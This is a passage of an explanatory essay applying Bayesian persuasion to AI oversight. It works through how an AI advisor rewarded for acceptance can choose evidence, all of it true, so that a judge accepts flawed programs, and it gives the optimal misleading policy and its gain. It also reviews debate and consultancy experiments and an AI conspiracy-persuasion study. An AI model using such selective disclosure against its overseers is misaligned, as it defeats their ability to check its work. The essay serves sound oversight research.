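# How a Judge's Prior Beliefs Determine Whether Misleading It Pays

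## Judges, advisors and starting beliefs

Information design is the branch of economics that studies how one party selects evidence to influence another party's decision. Its standard examples come from courts, lobbying and advertising, but AI safety researchers have begun to apply it to a newer case. A *judge*, either a person or an AI model, has to accept or reject a claim. An *advisor*, an AI system that knows more than the judge about whether the claim is true, supplies the evidence and receives a reward whenever the judge accepts. Whether the advisor does better by informing the judge or by misleading it depends largely on how likely the judge thought the claim was to be true before seeing any evidence.

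### Work the judge cannot check

The obvious defence against a self-interested advisor is to check its work, and for many tasks this is enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They can't perform others but can recognise success, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks, the behaviour is too hard to follow, or the answer has a flaw too subtle for a person to find. Top-level play in the board game Go is an example, because nobody can rate a move by the game-playing program AlphaZero without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.

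The judge often has to rule anyway, because training depends on the ruling. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of fine-tuning language models, people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those scores, and the imitated scores become the reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. *Scalable oversight* is the general problem of verifying the outputs of systems that have information their supervisors lack.

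This problem is already common. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, start from users who receive arguments they could not have produced themselves, such as multistep derivations and audits of long schedules. The judge may also be a machine. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models mark the answers of stronger ones. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of a set of abstract visual puzzles on its own, while the weaker model could solve 12.5%.

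### One advisor or two debaters

Experimenters have mostly studied two ways of getting help to such a judge. In *consultancy*, a single advisor argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for their experiments, which used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The consultant had read the story, but the judge had not. The consultant was randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer, and could argue freely and reveal short quotations that the software verified as verbatim. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. With human consultants, judges picked the right answer 74% of the time.

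Forcing the advisor to argue for a falsehood half the time is deliberately harsh. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also ran *open consultancy*, in which the advisor chooses which answer to defend. Their judges, also language models, were as convinced when the advisor chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect the judge in a consultancy.

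The two designs also differ in how often the advisor's claims are true. Half are true when a coin flip decides which answer the advisor defends. If the advisor chooses, the share of true claims equals its own accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 74% for the stronger models that Elasky and colleagues used. A judge that carries expectations from one design into the other therefore starts with the wrong estimate of how likely the advisor's claims are to be true.

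Irving and colleagues proposed the other arrangement, *debate*, five years before the consultancy experiments. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind.

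The judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. The hope is that when both debaters play well, this path is good evidence about the rest of the tree. Complexity theory offers an analogy for what debate could achieve in principle. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time (roughly, one that can do only a modest amount of checking), a single advisor can convince it of answers to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that the judge can verify. Two perfect debaters can lead the same judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be far larger. Whether debate works with real judges depends on the proposal's central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

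Irving and colleagues tried a small version with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Both debaters saw the whole image, and each revealed three pixels. One defended the true digit and the other a false one. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games.

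In the original game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Most later experiments assign them opposite answers. Below, a *debater* is one of two AI systems that argue for opposite answers and are rewarded for convincing the judge.

Irving and colleagues list the judge's starting beliefs as one reason for worry. Suppose Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. Bob gets only one line of argument, and it may rest on premises the judge does not share. People also tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. To say how much a starting belief matters, we need a way to quantify it.

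### Prior, posterior and threshold

The *base rate*, written p, is the share of claims of a given kind that are true. The *prior*, q, is the probability the judge gives a claim of that kind before seeing any evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability the judge gives it afterwards. A *calibrated* judge has q = p. Textbook models usually assume this, so the distinction between the base rate and the prior is easy to miss.

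What connects prior and posterior is the *likelihood ratio* of the evidence: how many times likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule takes its simplest form in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A judge with a prior of 30% has prior odds of 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/3 raises those odds to 1, which is a posterior of 50%. Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true, and a report accompanies every true claim and three in seven of the false ones. The report's likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 3/7, or 7/3. It accompanies 30 true claims and 30 false ones, so a judge who sees it should think the claim is as likely to be true as false.

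A judge also needs a rule for acting on the posterior. The *threshold*, t, is the lowest posterior at which it accepts. The judge can set t by comparing the losses from its two possible mistakes. If a wrong acceptance causes a loss of a and a wrong rejection causes a loss of b, then accepting at posterior x has an expected loss of (1 − x)a and rejecting has one of xb. The two are equal at x = a/(a + b), so equal losses give a threshold of 50%, and a judge for whom a wrong acceptance is nine times as bad as a wrong rejection should accept only at 90% or above.

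A judge accepts a claim when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at least the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. With a threshold of 50%, a judge that starts at 10% needs a ratio of 9, one that starts at 30% needs 7/3, one that starts at 45% needs 11/9, and one that starts at 50% needs no evidence.

The example used throughout is an AI system that writes programs and claims that each one contains no security flaw. The claim is true for 30% of the programs (p = 0.3), and the judge accepts a claim when its posterior probability of being true is at least 50% (t = 0.5). These numbers come from the prosecutor example that introduces the theory in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A calibrated judge with no evidence rejects every claim and is right 70% of the time. If the advisor showed it everything, the judge would accept every true claim and reject every false one.

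### Three things called misleading

People use "misleading" to mean at least three things. One is making a false statement. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a message as a lie if its accepted meaning excludes what the speaker believes to be true. The definition doesn't depend on the listener's reaction, so a message can be a lie even if nobody believes it.

A statement can also mislead by being true without being the whole truth. The liar in the digit game misled the judge while revealing only genuine pixels. It did best with certain digits, and passing off a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence.

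Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured how much this kind of selection can change ordinary people's beliefs. Participants discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue for the theory. Without further instructions, the model raised their belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When it was also told to use only accurate arguments, the rise was 4.6 points. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations, which accounted for part of the drop, and about 6% of its claims were still plainly false. But belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of the accurate-arguments conversations with the most accurate claims. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model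 agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that AI models in the judge's position also accept unsupported claims assembled from true fragments.

The last sense applies to a rule rather than to any single statement. A *reporting policy* is an advisor's rule for deciding what evidence to show in each case; economists call it a signal or an experiment. *Full disclosure* is the policy of showing the judge everything the advisor knows. From here on, *misleading* means choosing evidence, true or false, so that the judge accepts claims it would reject under full disclosure.

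In the running example, suppose the advisor can choose which security scan to run on each program. It shows a clean scan for each of the 30 sound programs. For 30 of the 70 flawed programs, it picks a scan that misses the flaw and shows that clean result too. For the other 40, it shows the flaw. No scan result is forged, and the judge knows both the policy and why the advisor chose it. When the judge sees a clean scan, it computes a posterior of 50% that the program is sound and accepts it, which is correct given what it has seen. It still accepts 30 flawed programs that it would have rejected had it seen everything.

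So a policy can mislead a judge who reasons perfectly. The judge correctly believes that half of the programs with a clean scan are sound, but it lacks the information to tell which ones, and better reasoning will not supply that. Sobel reaches a similar conclusion by another route. He calls a message deceptive if some other available message would have left the listener's belief closer to the truth, and he shows that such deception does not require a lie and can persist even when the listener understands the speaker's strategy. The definition used here concerns decisions rather than beliefs, so it is closer to what Sobel calls damage, which is behaviour that leaves the listener making a worse decision than it would have if the speaker had acted differently.

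### The question for alignment

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, chose scalable oversight for training honest AI as its initial focus (Hilton 2025, *UK AISI Alignment Team*). The information-design part of the Institute's research agenda includes two questions directly relevant to judges and their beliefs (UK AISI, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*). The first is how debate interacts with optimal information revelation by AI systems whose objectives may differ from ours, and under what assumptions debate fails. The second is whether, if the judge knows that a misaligned AI wants to deceive it, we can design mechanisms that make it worthwhile for the AI to send more useful information, for instance by limiting the form of its messages. The Institute also asks how far the answers hold if the judge makes errors and has limited rationality.

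UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants of the Institute's Alignment Project. One funds work on mechanism and information design by the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues. Their project concerns how AI systems adapt to users' preferences and what such systems should remember or forget, so it addresses the judge's beliefs only indirectly.

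*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) partly answers the question about useful information. In its model, a human guesses the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. An AI that knows the answers chooses its reporting policy to make the human say "yes" as often as possible. The human knows the policy and the correct prior. If the questions are independent, the human does no better than by ignoring the AI and guessing from the prior. The same is true in the running example. Under the policy of selected scans, the judge correctly accepts 30 programs in a hundred and correctly rejects 40, for a total of 70 correct rulings. It would also get 70 right by rejecting every program unseen.

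The human's expected score can rise more when questions are correlated, because what the judge learns about one answer carries over to others and the AI cannot slant each answer separately. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-question case in which the score rises by about a quarter, and they prove that it can never rise by more than half.

In this model, a judge loses nothing by listening to a hostile advisor, provided the judge's prior is correct. Suppose the judge in the running example starts out believing that each claim has a 45% chance of being true, when only 30% of the claims are. By Bayes' rule, the advisor can now attach a clean scan to nine of every eleven flawed programs and the judge will still accept them. The judge would then rule correctly about 43% of the time, far less often than if it had never consulted the advisor.

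## Calculating what one advisor gains by misleading

When the judge's prior is correct, the advisor's gain from misleading depends on two numbers, the base rate p and the threshold t. The calculation uses the model that Kamenica and Gentzkow published in 2011, which economists call Bayesian persuasion. A sender (here, the advisor) tries to influence a receiver (the judge), and both start with the same prior. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out the order of play, which for a single claim looks like this:

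1. The advisor chooses a reporting policy.
2. The judge learns which policy the advisor chose.
3. Chance settles whether the claim is true, with probability p.
4. Chance picks the result the judge will see, using the odds that the policy sets for true claims and for false ones.
5. The judge sees the result.
6. The judge updates by Bayes' rule, then accepts or rejects.

Only step 1 involves strategy. After that, the judge just calculates which action is better and takes it. The advisor has to deliver whatever result its policy produces, even one that doesn't help the advisor, which is a strong assumption about an AI system. But the advisor doesn't need to know the truth for certain. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the truth stand for whatever the most informative available test would show, so "secure" could mean that a program would pass the best audit the advisor can run.

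### The prosecutor's investigation

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduce the model with a prosecutor and a trial judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the threshold for convicting is 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's reporting policy is the choice of how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies the same game to court cases, with language models as the prosecution and the court.

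An investigation that reveals nothing leads to no convictions, since guilt is less likely than innocence. One that reveals everything leads to a conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation reports every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones as guilty, the same proportions as in the selected security scans. The judge convicts everyone with a "guilty" report, which is 60 of every 100 defendants, despite knowing that 70 of the 100 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

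No other investigation would win the prosecutor more convictions. If this one sometimes cleared a guilty defendant, the prosecutor could report that defendant as guilty instead, which would add a conviction and make "guilty" reports more credible. If a "guilty" report left the judge 55% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could report more innocent defendants as guilty until the judge was only 50% sure, and win more convictions. The best investigation therefore leaves the judge certain of innocence when acquitting and exactly undecided when convicting.

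The other 60 reports are believable because the investigation clears 40 innocent defendants. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the same effect in sales. A car dealer who frankly tells some customers that a model will not suit them gains credibility with the rest, ideally just enough for them to buy.

As with the scans, the judge gains nothing from the investigation. It is right 70% of the time, as it would be if it acquitted everyone unheard, because it is exactly undecided each time it convicts. If it had acquitted those 60 defendants too, it would have acquitted everyone and been right just as often on average. The investigation does contain information, but the prosecutor has designed it so that the information doesn't make the judge's verdicts more accurate.

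### Why the posteriors average to the prior

The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge with a posterior of 50% in 60% of cases and zero in the other 40%. The average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. The two are equal under every reporting policy when the judge is calibrated and knows the policy. If a judge correctly holds a posterior of 50% about 60 defendants, 30 of them are guilty. The number of guilty defendants across all the groups must equal the number at the start.

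Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* if it averages to the prior. An advisor can't make the judge more confident in a claim on average, since a judge who expected to become more confident should have been more confident already. So if some of the advisor's messages raise the judge's confidence, others must lower it.

The prosecutor gains anyway because the verdict does not change in proportion to the judge's belief in guilt. Bad news lowers that belief from 30% to zero but doesn't affect the verdict, because the judge was already going to acquit. Good news raises it from 30% to 50%, which changes the verdict.

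The advisor's only restriction is that the judge's posteriors must average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors with that average, some policy produces it, and they show how to find that policy. The probability that a guilty defendant receives a given report equals the posterior probability of guilt after that report, times how often the report appears, divided by the prior probability of guilt. For the "guilty" report this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1. The same calculation for innocent defendants, using the probabilities of innocence, gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7. The advisor can therefore first decide what it wants the judge to believe and how often, then work out which subpoenas and forensic tests to use.

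The share of claims the judge accepts, A, therefore has a ceiling. Each time the judge accepts, its posterior is at least t, so those cases alone contribute at least A × t to the average posterior. That average is p, so A can't exceed p/t. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.5, the ceiling is 60%, exactly the share the prosecutor achieves.

### The concave closure

A graph can give the same answer, and it also works for advisors with other kinds of reward. The horizontal axis shows the judge's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the advisor's expected payoff at that posterior. An advisor that cares only about acceptance has a payoff of 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it, so its graph is a single step.

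A policy that produces two posteriors gives two points on this graph. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the advisor's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points. Full disclosure, for example, joins the point at posterior 0 and payoff 0 to the point at posterior 1 and payoff 1. At a prior of 0.3, that line has a height of 0.3. Silence leaves the judge at the prior, where the step has a height of 0. The prosecutor's policy joins the bottom left corner to the top edge of the step, at posterior 0.5 and payoff 1. At the same prior, that line has a height of 0.6.

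Plotting the greatest height found this way for every possible prior gives the *concave closure*, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the payoff graph. A curve is concave if a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. The closure's height at the judge's prior is the most the advisor can get. For the step with t = 0.5, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, and is flat after that.

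The technique is much older than the 2011 paper. In the late 1960s the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired a group of economists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One worry was that how the Americans negotiated over a series of conferences might reveal to the Russians what weapons the United States had. Aumann and Maschler developed the concave closure to analyse repeated games of that kind. Kamenica recounts that for decades economists used it only in the theory of repeated games, until they wrote models in which choosing what information to provide was an explicit move.

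How much the advisor discloses depends on the shape of the payoff curve. If the payoff is convex in the judge's belief, the curve bends upwards and lines between its points lie above it, so the longest line gives the highest payoff and the advisor discloses everything. If the payoff is concave, no line rises above the curve and the advisor does best by saying nothing. The step is neither convex nor concave, and its concave closure shows that partial disclosure is best when the judge's prior is below the threshold.

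The reward given to an advisor therefore matters a good deal. Some arithmetic with a base rate of 30% illustrates this:

- Suppose the advisor's reward is the square of the judge's posterior, which is convex. It gets 0.30 on average from full disclosure and 0.09 from silence.
- If the reward is the square root of the posterior, which is concave, full disclosure still yields 0.30 but silence yields about 0.55.
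- If the reward is the posterior itself, every policy yields 0.30.

In the last case, the advisor has no reason to mislead or inform a calibrated judge. In the prosecutor example, the incentive to mislead exists because a reward that depends only on acceptance or rejection makes the prosecutor's payoff jump at the threshold.

The curvature can also depend on how far the two parties' interests overlap. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist decides what study to commission for a politician who wants to choose the socially best policy. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed extreme one. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist's payoff is convex and the lobbyist commissions a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, the lobbyist commissions no study. This choice doesn't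 depend on how extreme the fixed policy is, because a more extreme one lowers the lobbyist's payoff by the same amount whatever the study shows.

### The gain over full disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow measure the sender's gain relative to silence. Here, the gain from misleading is instead the sender's gain relative to full disclosure. The formula below is not in their paper, but it follows from their model in a few lines.

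Under full disclosure the judge accepts exactly the true claims, a share p. If p is below t, the advisor's best policy raises the acceptance rate to p/t, so the gain is

p/t − p = p(1 − t)/t.

If p is at or above t, a judge that sees nothing accepts everything. The advisor can say nothing and have an acceptance rate of 100%, so the gain is

1 − p.

Both expressions equal 1 − t when p = t. In the running example of programs and security flaws, p is 0.3 and t is 0.5, so the gain is 30 percentage points.

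The judge accepts every true claim under the advisor's best policy, just as it does under full disclosure. The advisor's gain is therefore the share of all claims that are false but accepted. When the judge's prior is below the threshold t, the advisor can get (1 − t)/t false claims accepted for each true one. That is one false claim for each true one at a threshold of 50%, one for every four at 80%, and one for every nine at 90%. When the prior is at or above the threshold, the judge accepts all the false claims.

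The table shows the results of these formulas for five base rates and two thresholds.

| Base rate (p) | Accepted under full disclosure | Most accepted, t = 0.5 | Gain, t = 0.5 | Most accepted, t = 0.8 | Gain, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| 0.3 | 30% | 60% | 30 points | 37.5% | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50 points | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
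| 0.7 | 70% | 100% | 30 points | 87.5% | 17.5 points |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 10 points | 100% | 10 points |

A published experiment provides a check on the acceptance rate p/t. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) had students play the game with an urn that held one red ball and two blue ones. The sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red, and the receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, so p was 1/3 and t was 1/2. In theory the sender should report every red ball and half of the blue ones as red, which produces a red guess two-thirds of the time. In a harder version, which Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) describe in an online appendix, the receiver earned only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, which raised t to 3/4. They calculate that the sender should now report five-sixths of the blue balls truthfully. The receiver would then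 guess red for all the red balls and a sixth of the blue ones, or 4/9 of the time, which matches p/t (1/3 divided by 3/4). The sender's gain in acceptances over full disclosure falls from 33 percentage points to 11.

For any threshold t strictly between 0 and 1, the gain is zero only when the base rate p is 0 or 1, so any uncertainty about the claims makes misleading worthwhile. As p increases from 0, the gain rises in a straight line to its peak of 1 − t at p = t, then falls by one point for each extra point of base rate. With a threshold of 80%, the gain rises slowly to a peak of 20 points at a base rate of 80%, then falls steeply.

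A stricter judge reduces the gain only if its threshold is above the base rate. When half the claims are true, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the gain from 50 points to 12.5. When 90% are true, the same increase makes no difference, because the judge still accepts every claim unseen.

The gain can also be small because few claims are false, which is not reassuring if the judge accepts all of them. At a base rate of 90%, the gain is only 10 points, but every false claim is accepted. With a threshold of 50%, the advisor gets one in nine of its false claims accepted when the base rate is 10%, three in seven when it is 30%, and all of them when it is 50% or higher. This proportion shows how often a flawed program will pass, while the gain is the better guide to how strongly training on the judge's verdicts would reward an advisor for misleading.

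At thresholds other than 50%, the result that the judge learns nothing useful has to be stated in terms of expected loss rather than accuracy. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.8, the judge accepts 37.5 claims in 100, of which 30 are true, and it is right 92.5% of the time. If it rejected everything, it would be right only 70% of the time. However, a threshold of 80% means that a wrong acceptance is four times as bad as a wrong rejection, so the 7.5 wrong acceptances add up to the same loss as the 30 wrong rejections the judge would make by rejecting everything. At every threshold, a calibrated judge facing an advisor that uses its best policy has the same expected loss as it would have with no evidence.

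All these gains are maximums. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender does at least as well in their model as in any other communication game between the same two parties, including games where it can't commit to a policy. A real advisor may do much worse, but it cannot do better than p/t against a judge who has the correct prior and reasons correctly.

### Silence as the benchmark

The advisor's gain can instead be measured against silence. A judge with a prior below the threshold rejects everything if it hears nothing, so the gain is the whole acceptance rate, p/t. For the prosecutor this is 60 percentage points, half of which come from convicting guilty people, as an honest prosecutor would also do. The gain approaches 100 points as the prior approaches the threshold, then drops to zero once the prior reaches it, because the judge already accepts everything. Fréchette and colleagues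 note that in this range the sender's best policy is to reveal nothing, regardless of how much it can commit to.

Suppose the code-writing system improves, so that 70% of its programs are secure instead of 30%. The judge knows the new base rate and its threshold is still 50%, so it accepts every program without looking, including the 30 in each hundred that contain a flaw. The advisor knows which 30 they are and says nothing. By Kamenica and Gentzkow's measure, the advisor has gained nothing from persuasion, because it did not change the judge's decisions. Compared with full disclosure, it has gained 30 points, the same as when only 30% of the programs were secure and it had to choose its scans carefully.

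We can measure an advisor's gain against either silence or full disclosure. The gain over silence is how much the advisor benefits from being able to communicate at all. The gain over full disclosure is what the advisor would give up by being honest, so it is the one to use when deciding whether a judge's verdicts reward honesty.

The choice of benchmark affects how to read experiments on AI models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) train and test models as senders. They use the silence benchmark, defining a model's gain as its payoff minus the payoff it would have had from the receiver's prior. They expect gains to be largest when the receiver's prior is intermediate, because a receiver that already agrees leaves little room for improvement. An accept-or-reject advisor measured this way would score zero against any judge that starts at or above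 the threshold, even if the advisor was withholding proof that the claim in front of the judge was false. Cheng and You's receivers choose among seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", so there is usually a higher position left to aim for, and the gain need not fall so suddenly. Still, an advisor can score low on this measure while doing a great deal of harm by withholding evidence.

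### Ties at the threshold

The prosecutor's policy leaves the judge exactly undecided in 60% of cases, and the calculation assumes that an undecided judge convicts. *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) describes breaking ties in favour of the sender, here the prosecutor, as the standard assumption in this literature. The justification is mostly technical. If undecided judges acquitted, the prosecutor could aim for a posterior just above 50% and get almost 60% convictions, but a posterior slightly closer to 50% would always get more, so no policy would be best. Assuming that ties go to the sender ensures that a best policy exists and hardly changes the conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve.

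Real people don't always follow the convention. *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion”* (Lu, 2017) comments on a laboratory test by Quyen Nguyen in which senders put coloured cards into coloured envelopes and receivers guessed the colour of a card. The senders wanted them to guess red. Receivers made the better guess more than 90% of the time, but when red and blue were equally likely, they guessed red only about 60% of the time.

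A judge like that would remove most of the gain from the prosecutor's policy. If it convicted in 60% of the tied cases, the conviction rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, only six points above full disclosure. But the prosecutor can avoid the tie by including slightly fewer innocent defendants, so that a "guilty" report leaves the judge 51% sure of guilt. If the judge always convicts above 50%, the conviction rate is then 0.3/0.51, or about 59%, and the gain over full disclosure is 29 points instead of 30. Ties therefore matter very little to an advisor that can adjust its policy finely, but they matter a lot to one that has only a few policies to choose from, as Lu points out about the experiment.

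Receivers whose response rises gradually with the evidence are a bigger problem for the advisor. Fréchette and colleagues found this pattern on average in their urn experiment, where a posterior of just over 50% fell far short of guaranteeing a red guess. They estimated which policy would have earned senders the most against these receivers. The correlation they report implies that the sender would report about 63% of the blue balls truthfully under that policy, compared with 50% in theory, and that a "red" report would leave a Bayesian receiver about 57% sure that the ball was red. This policy is more honest than the theoretical one, but senders would still have earned more by concealing something than by revealing everything, and least by revealing nothing.

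### Test sets that are half true and half false

The advisor's gain peaks at p = t, which is awkward for experiments on AI advisors because they often meet that condition. Most consultancy experiments have a base rate of 50% by design. Kenton and colleagues balanced theirs exactly by having the consultant argue for both the correct and the incorrect answer to every question. Experimenters usually score the judge on whether it favours the right answer, so its threshold is also 50%. With that threshold and base rate, the advisor gains the most it can from misleading the judge, 50 points, and a calibrated judge facing the advisor's best policy does no better than a coin flip.

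Balanced sets also make the advisor's job easy. At most base rates below the threshold, it has to select its evidence carefully and give up some of its false claims. At p = t, it only has to argue equally well for every claim it defends. Its arguments then carry no information, so the judge stays at 50%, and the advisor succeeds completely if the judge breaks the tie by accepting. The advisor could settle the tie in its favor by exposing about two of every 50 false claims, which would raise the judge's posterior for the remaining claims to 51%.

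The measured results are less extreme. The human judges of Michael and colleagues were right 74% of the time, far better than a coin flip. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from one AI consultant, which had a 50% chance of being correct. Their accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With two opposed debaters, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. The experiment does not test the model, because the judges' own knowledge meant they did not start from an even guess on each claim, and the consultant did not choose which side to defend. Still, the consultant did not improve its judges' accuracy, which is what the model predicts for an advisor that argues equally well for true and false claims.

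More capable advisors may get closer to the maximum. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews an experiment in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, which made the judges less accurate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) criticises the balanced design for a different reason. It calls the design "Random Consultancy" and argues that it is too weak a baseline for debate, because it compares a judge who always hears both sides with one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own results. Under the gain formula, this weakness is specific to one point on the curve, so the size of debate's advantage on a balanced set may not carry over to claims with a different base rate.

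Testing a worst case is reasonable, as long as nobody takes it for a typical one. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' study had accuracies of about 60% to 74%. If they defended their own answers and could tell which were wrong, the formula gives a gain of 40 points at 60% accuracy and 26 points at 74% against a judge with a threshold of 50%, compared with 50 points on a balanced set. With a threshold of 80%, the order reverses, and the gains are 15 and 18.5 points, compared with 12.5 on a balanced set. A balanced test would therefore understate how much an advisor gains by misleading a stricter judge.

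## Checking what the advisor can prove, promise or merely assert

The 60% acceptance rate in the running example depends on the advisor keeping to a reporting policy that the judge knows, even for the 40 flawed programs where the policy requires it to show the flaw. Economists call this *commitment*. If the advisor could secretly show clean scans for those 40 programs too, a judge who expected this would stop trusting clean scans. Without commitment, the outcome at a given base rate depends on whether the advisor can prove its claims or only assert them.

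### Bare assertion

Suppose the advisor can only state that a program is secure or flawed, the judge cannot check, and nothing holds the advisor to a policy. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*, and the standard model is Crawford and Sobel's, from 1982. If some message got programs accepted, an advisor rewarded for each acceptance would send it for every program, flawed or not. The judge would then learn nothing from the message and would decide on the prior alone. With a threshold of 50%, a calibrated judge rejects everything at a base rate of 30% and accepts everything at 50% or more.

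Below the threshold, the advisor does worse than under full disclosure. The judge never accepts, but would accept 30% of the time if it could believe the advisor.

The advisor's payoff graph leads to the same conclusion. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) describes a result by Lipnowski and Ravid for senders who, like this advisor, want the same thing whatever the truth is. The best payoff they can get from cheap talk is the height at the prior of the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve that stays on or above the payoff graph and never rises again after falling. The accept-or-reject step never falls, so it is its own envelope, and cheap talk cannot raise the advisor's payoff above what the prior already gives.

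Cheap talk can carry information when the two parties' interests partly coincide. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) describes Crawford and Sobel's version, in which the truth is a number between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to that number, and the sender wants an action that is higher by a fixed bias, b. The sender can then credibly report a range but not an exact value. With b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "below 0.26" and "above 0.26", and the receiver responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. If the truth is exactly 0.26, the sender wants an action of 0.38, which is halfway between those responses, so it is indifferent between the messages. With b = 0.01, the sender can use up to seven ranges.

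Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave this game to eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias instead of giving a range. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (the messages reveal everything), the models averaged about 0.82 at b = 0.12, compared with the 0.18 that the theory predicts. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But the reasoning models could play strategically when the prompt stated how many ranges the theory calls for, giving a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages.

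### Evidence the advisor cannot forge

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold any of the data about a product but cannot misreport them. In the running example, if the advisor has a proof for each secure program and cannot fake one for a flawed program, it shows every proof, because the judge would otherwise reject the program. Only flawed programs then come without a proof, so the judge rejects those. The acceptance rate is 30%, as under full disclosure, and the advisor cannot gain by misleading the judge.

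The argument also works when quality comes in many grades. A salesman can always report everything, so none does worse than under full disclosure, which means the buyer never underestimates quality. The buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so none can be too high. Economists call this *unravelling*, and in Milgrom's model the buyer treats anything withheld with "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom points out that this requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) credits Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) with showing that, without such verification, a sender with bad evidence can keep quiet and pass for one with none if senders sometimes have no evidence.

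Suppose a proof exists for only half of the secure programs, and the advisor shows it whenever it exists. Silence then accompanies the other half of the secure programs, a share p/2 of all claims, and every flawed program, a share 1 − p. The posterior after silence is

(p/2) / (p/2 + 1 − p) = p/(2 − p),

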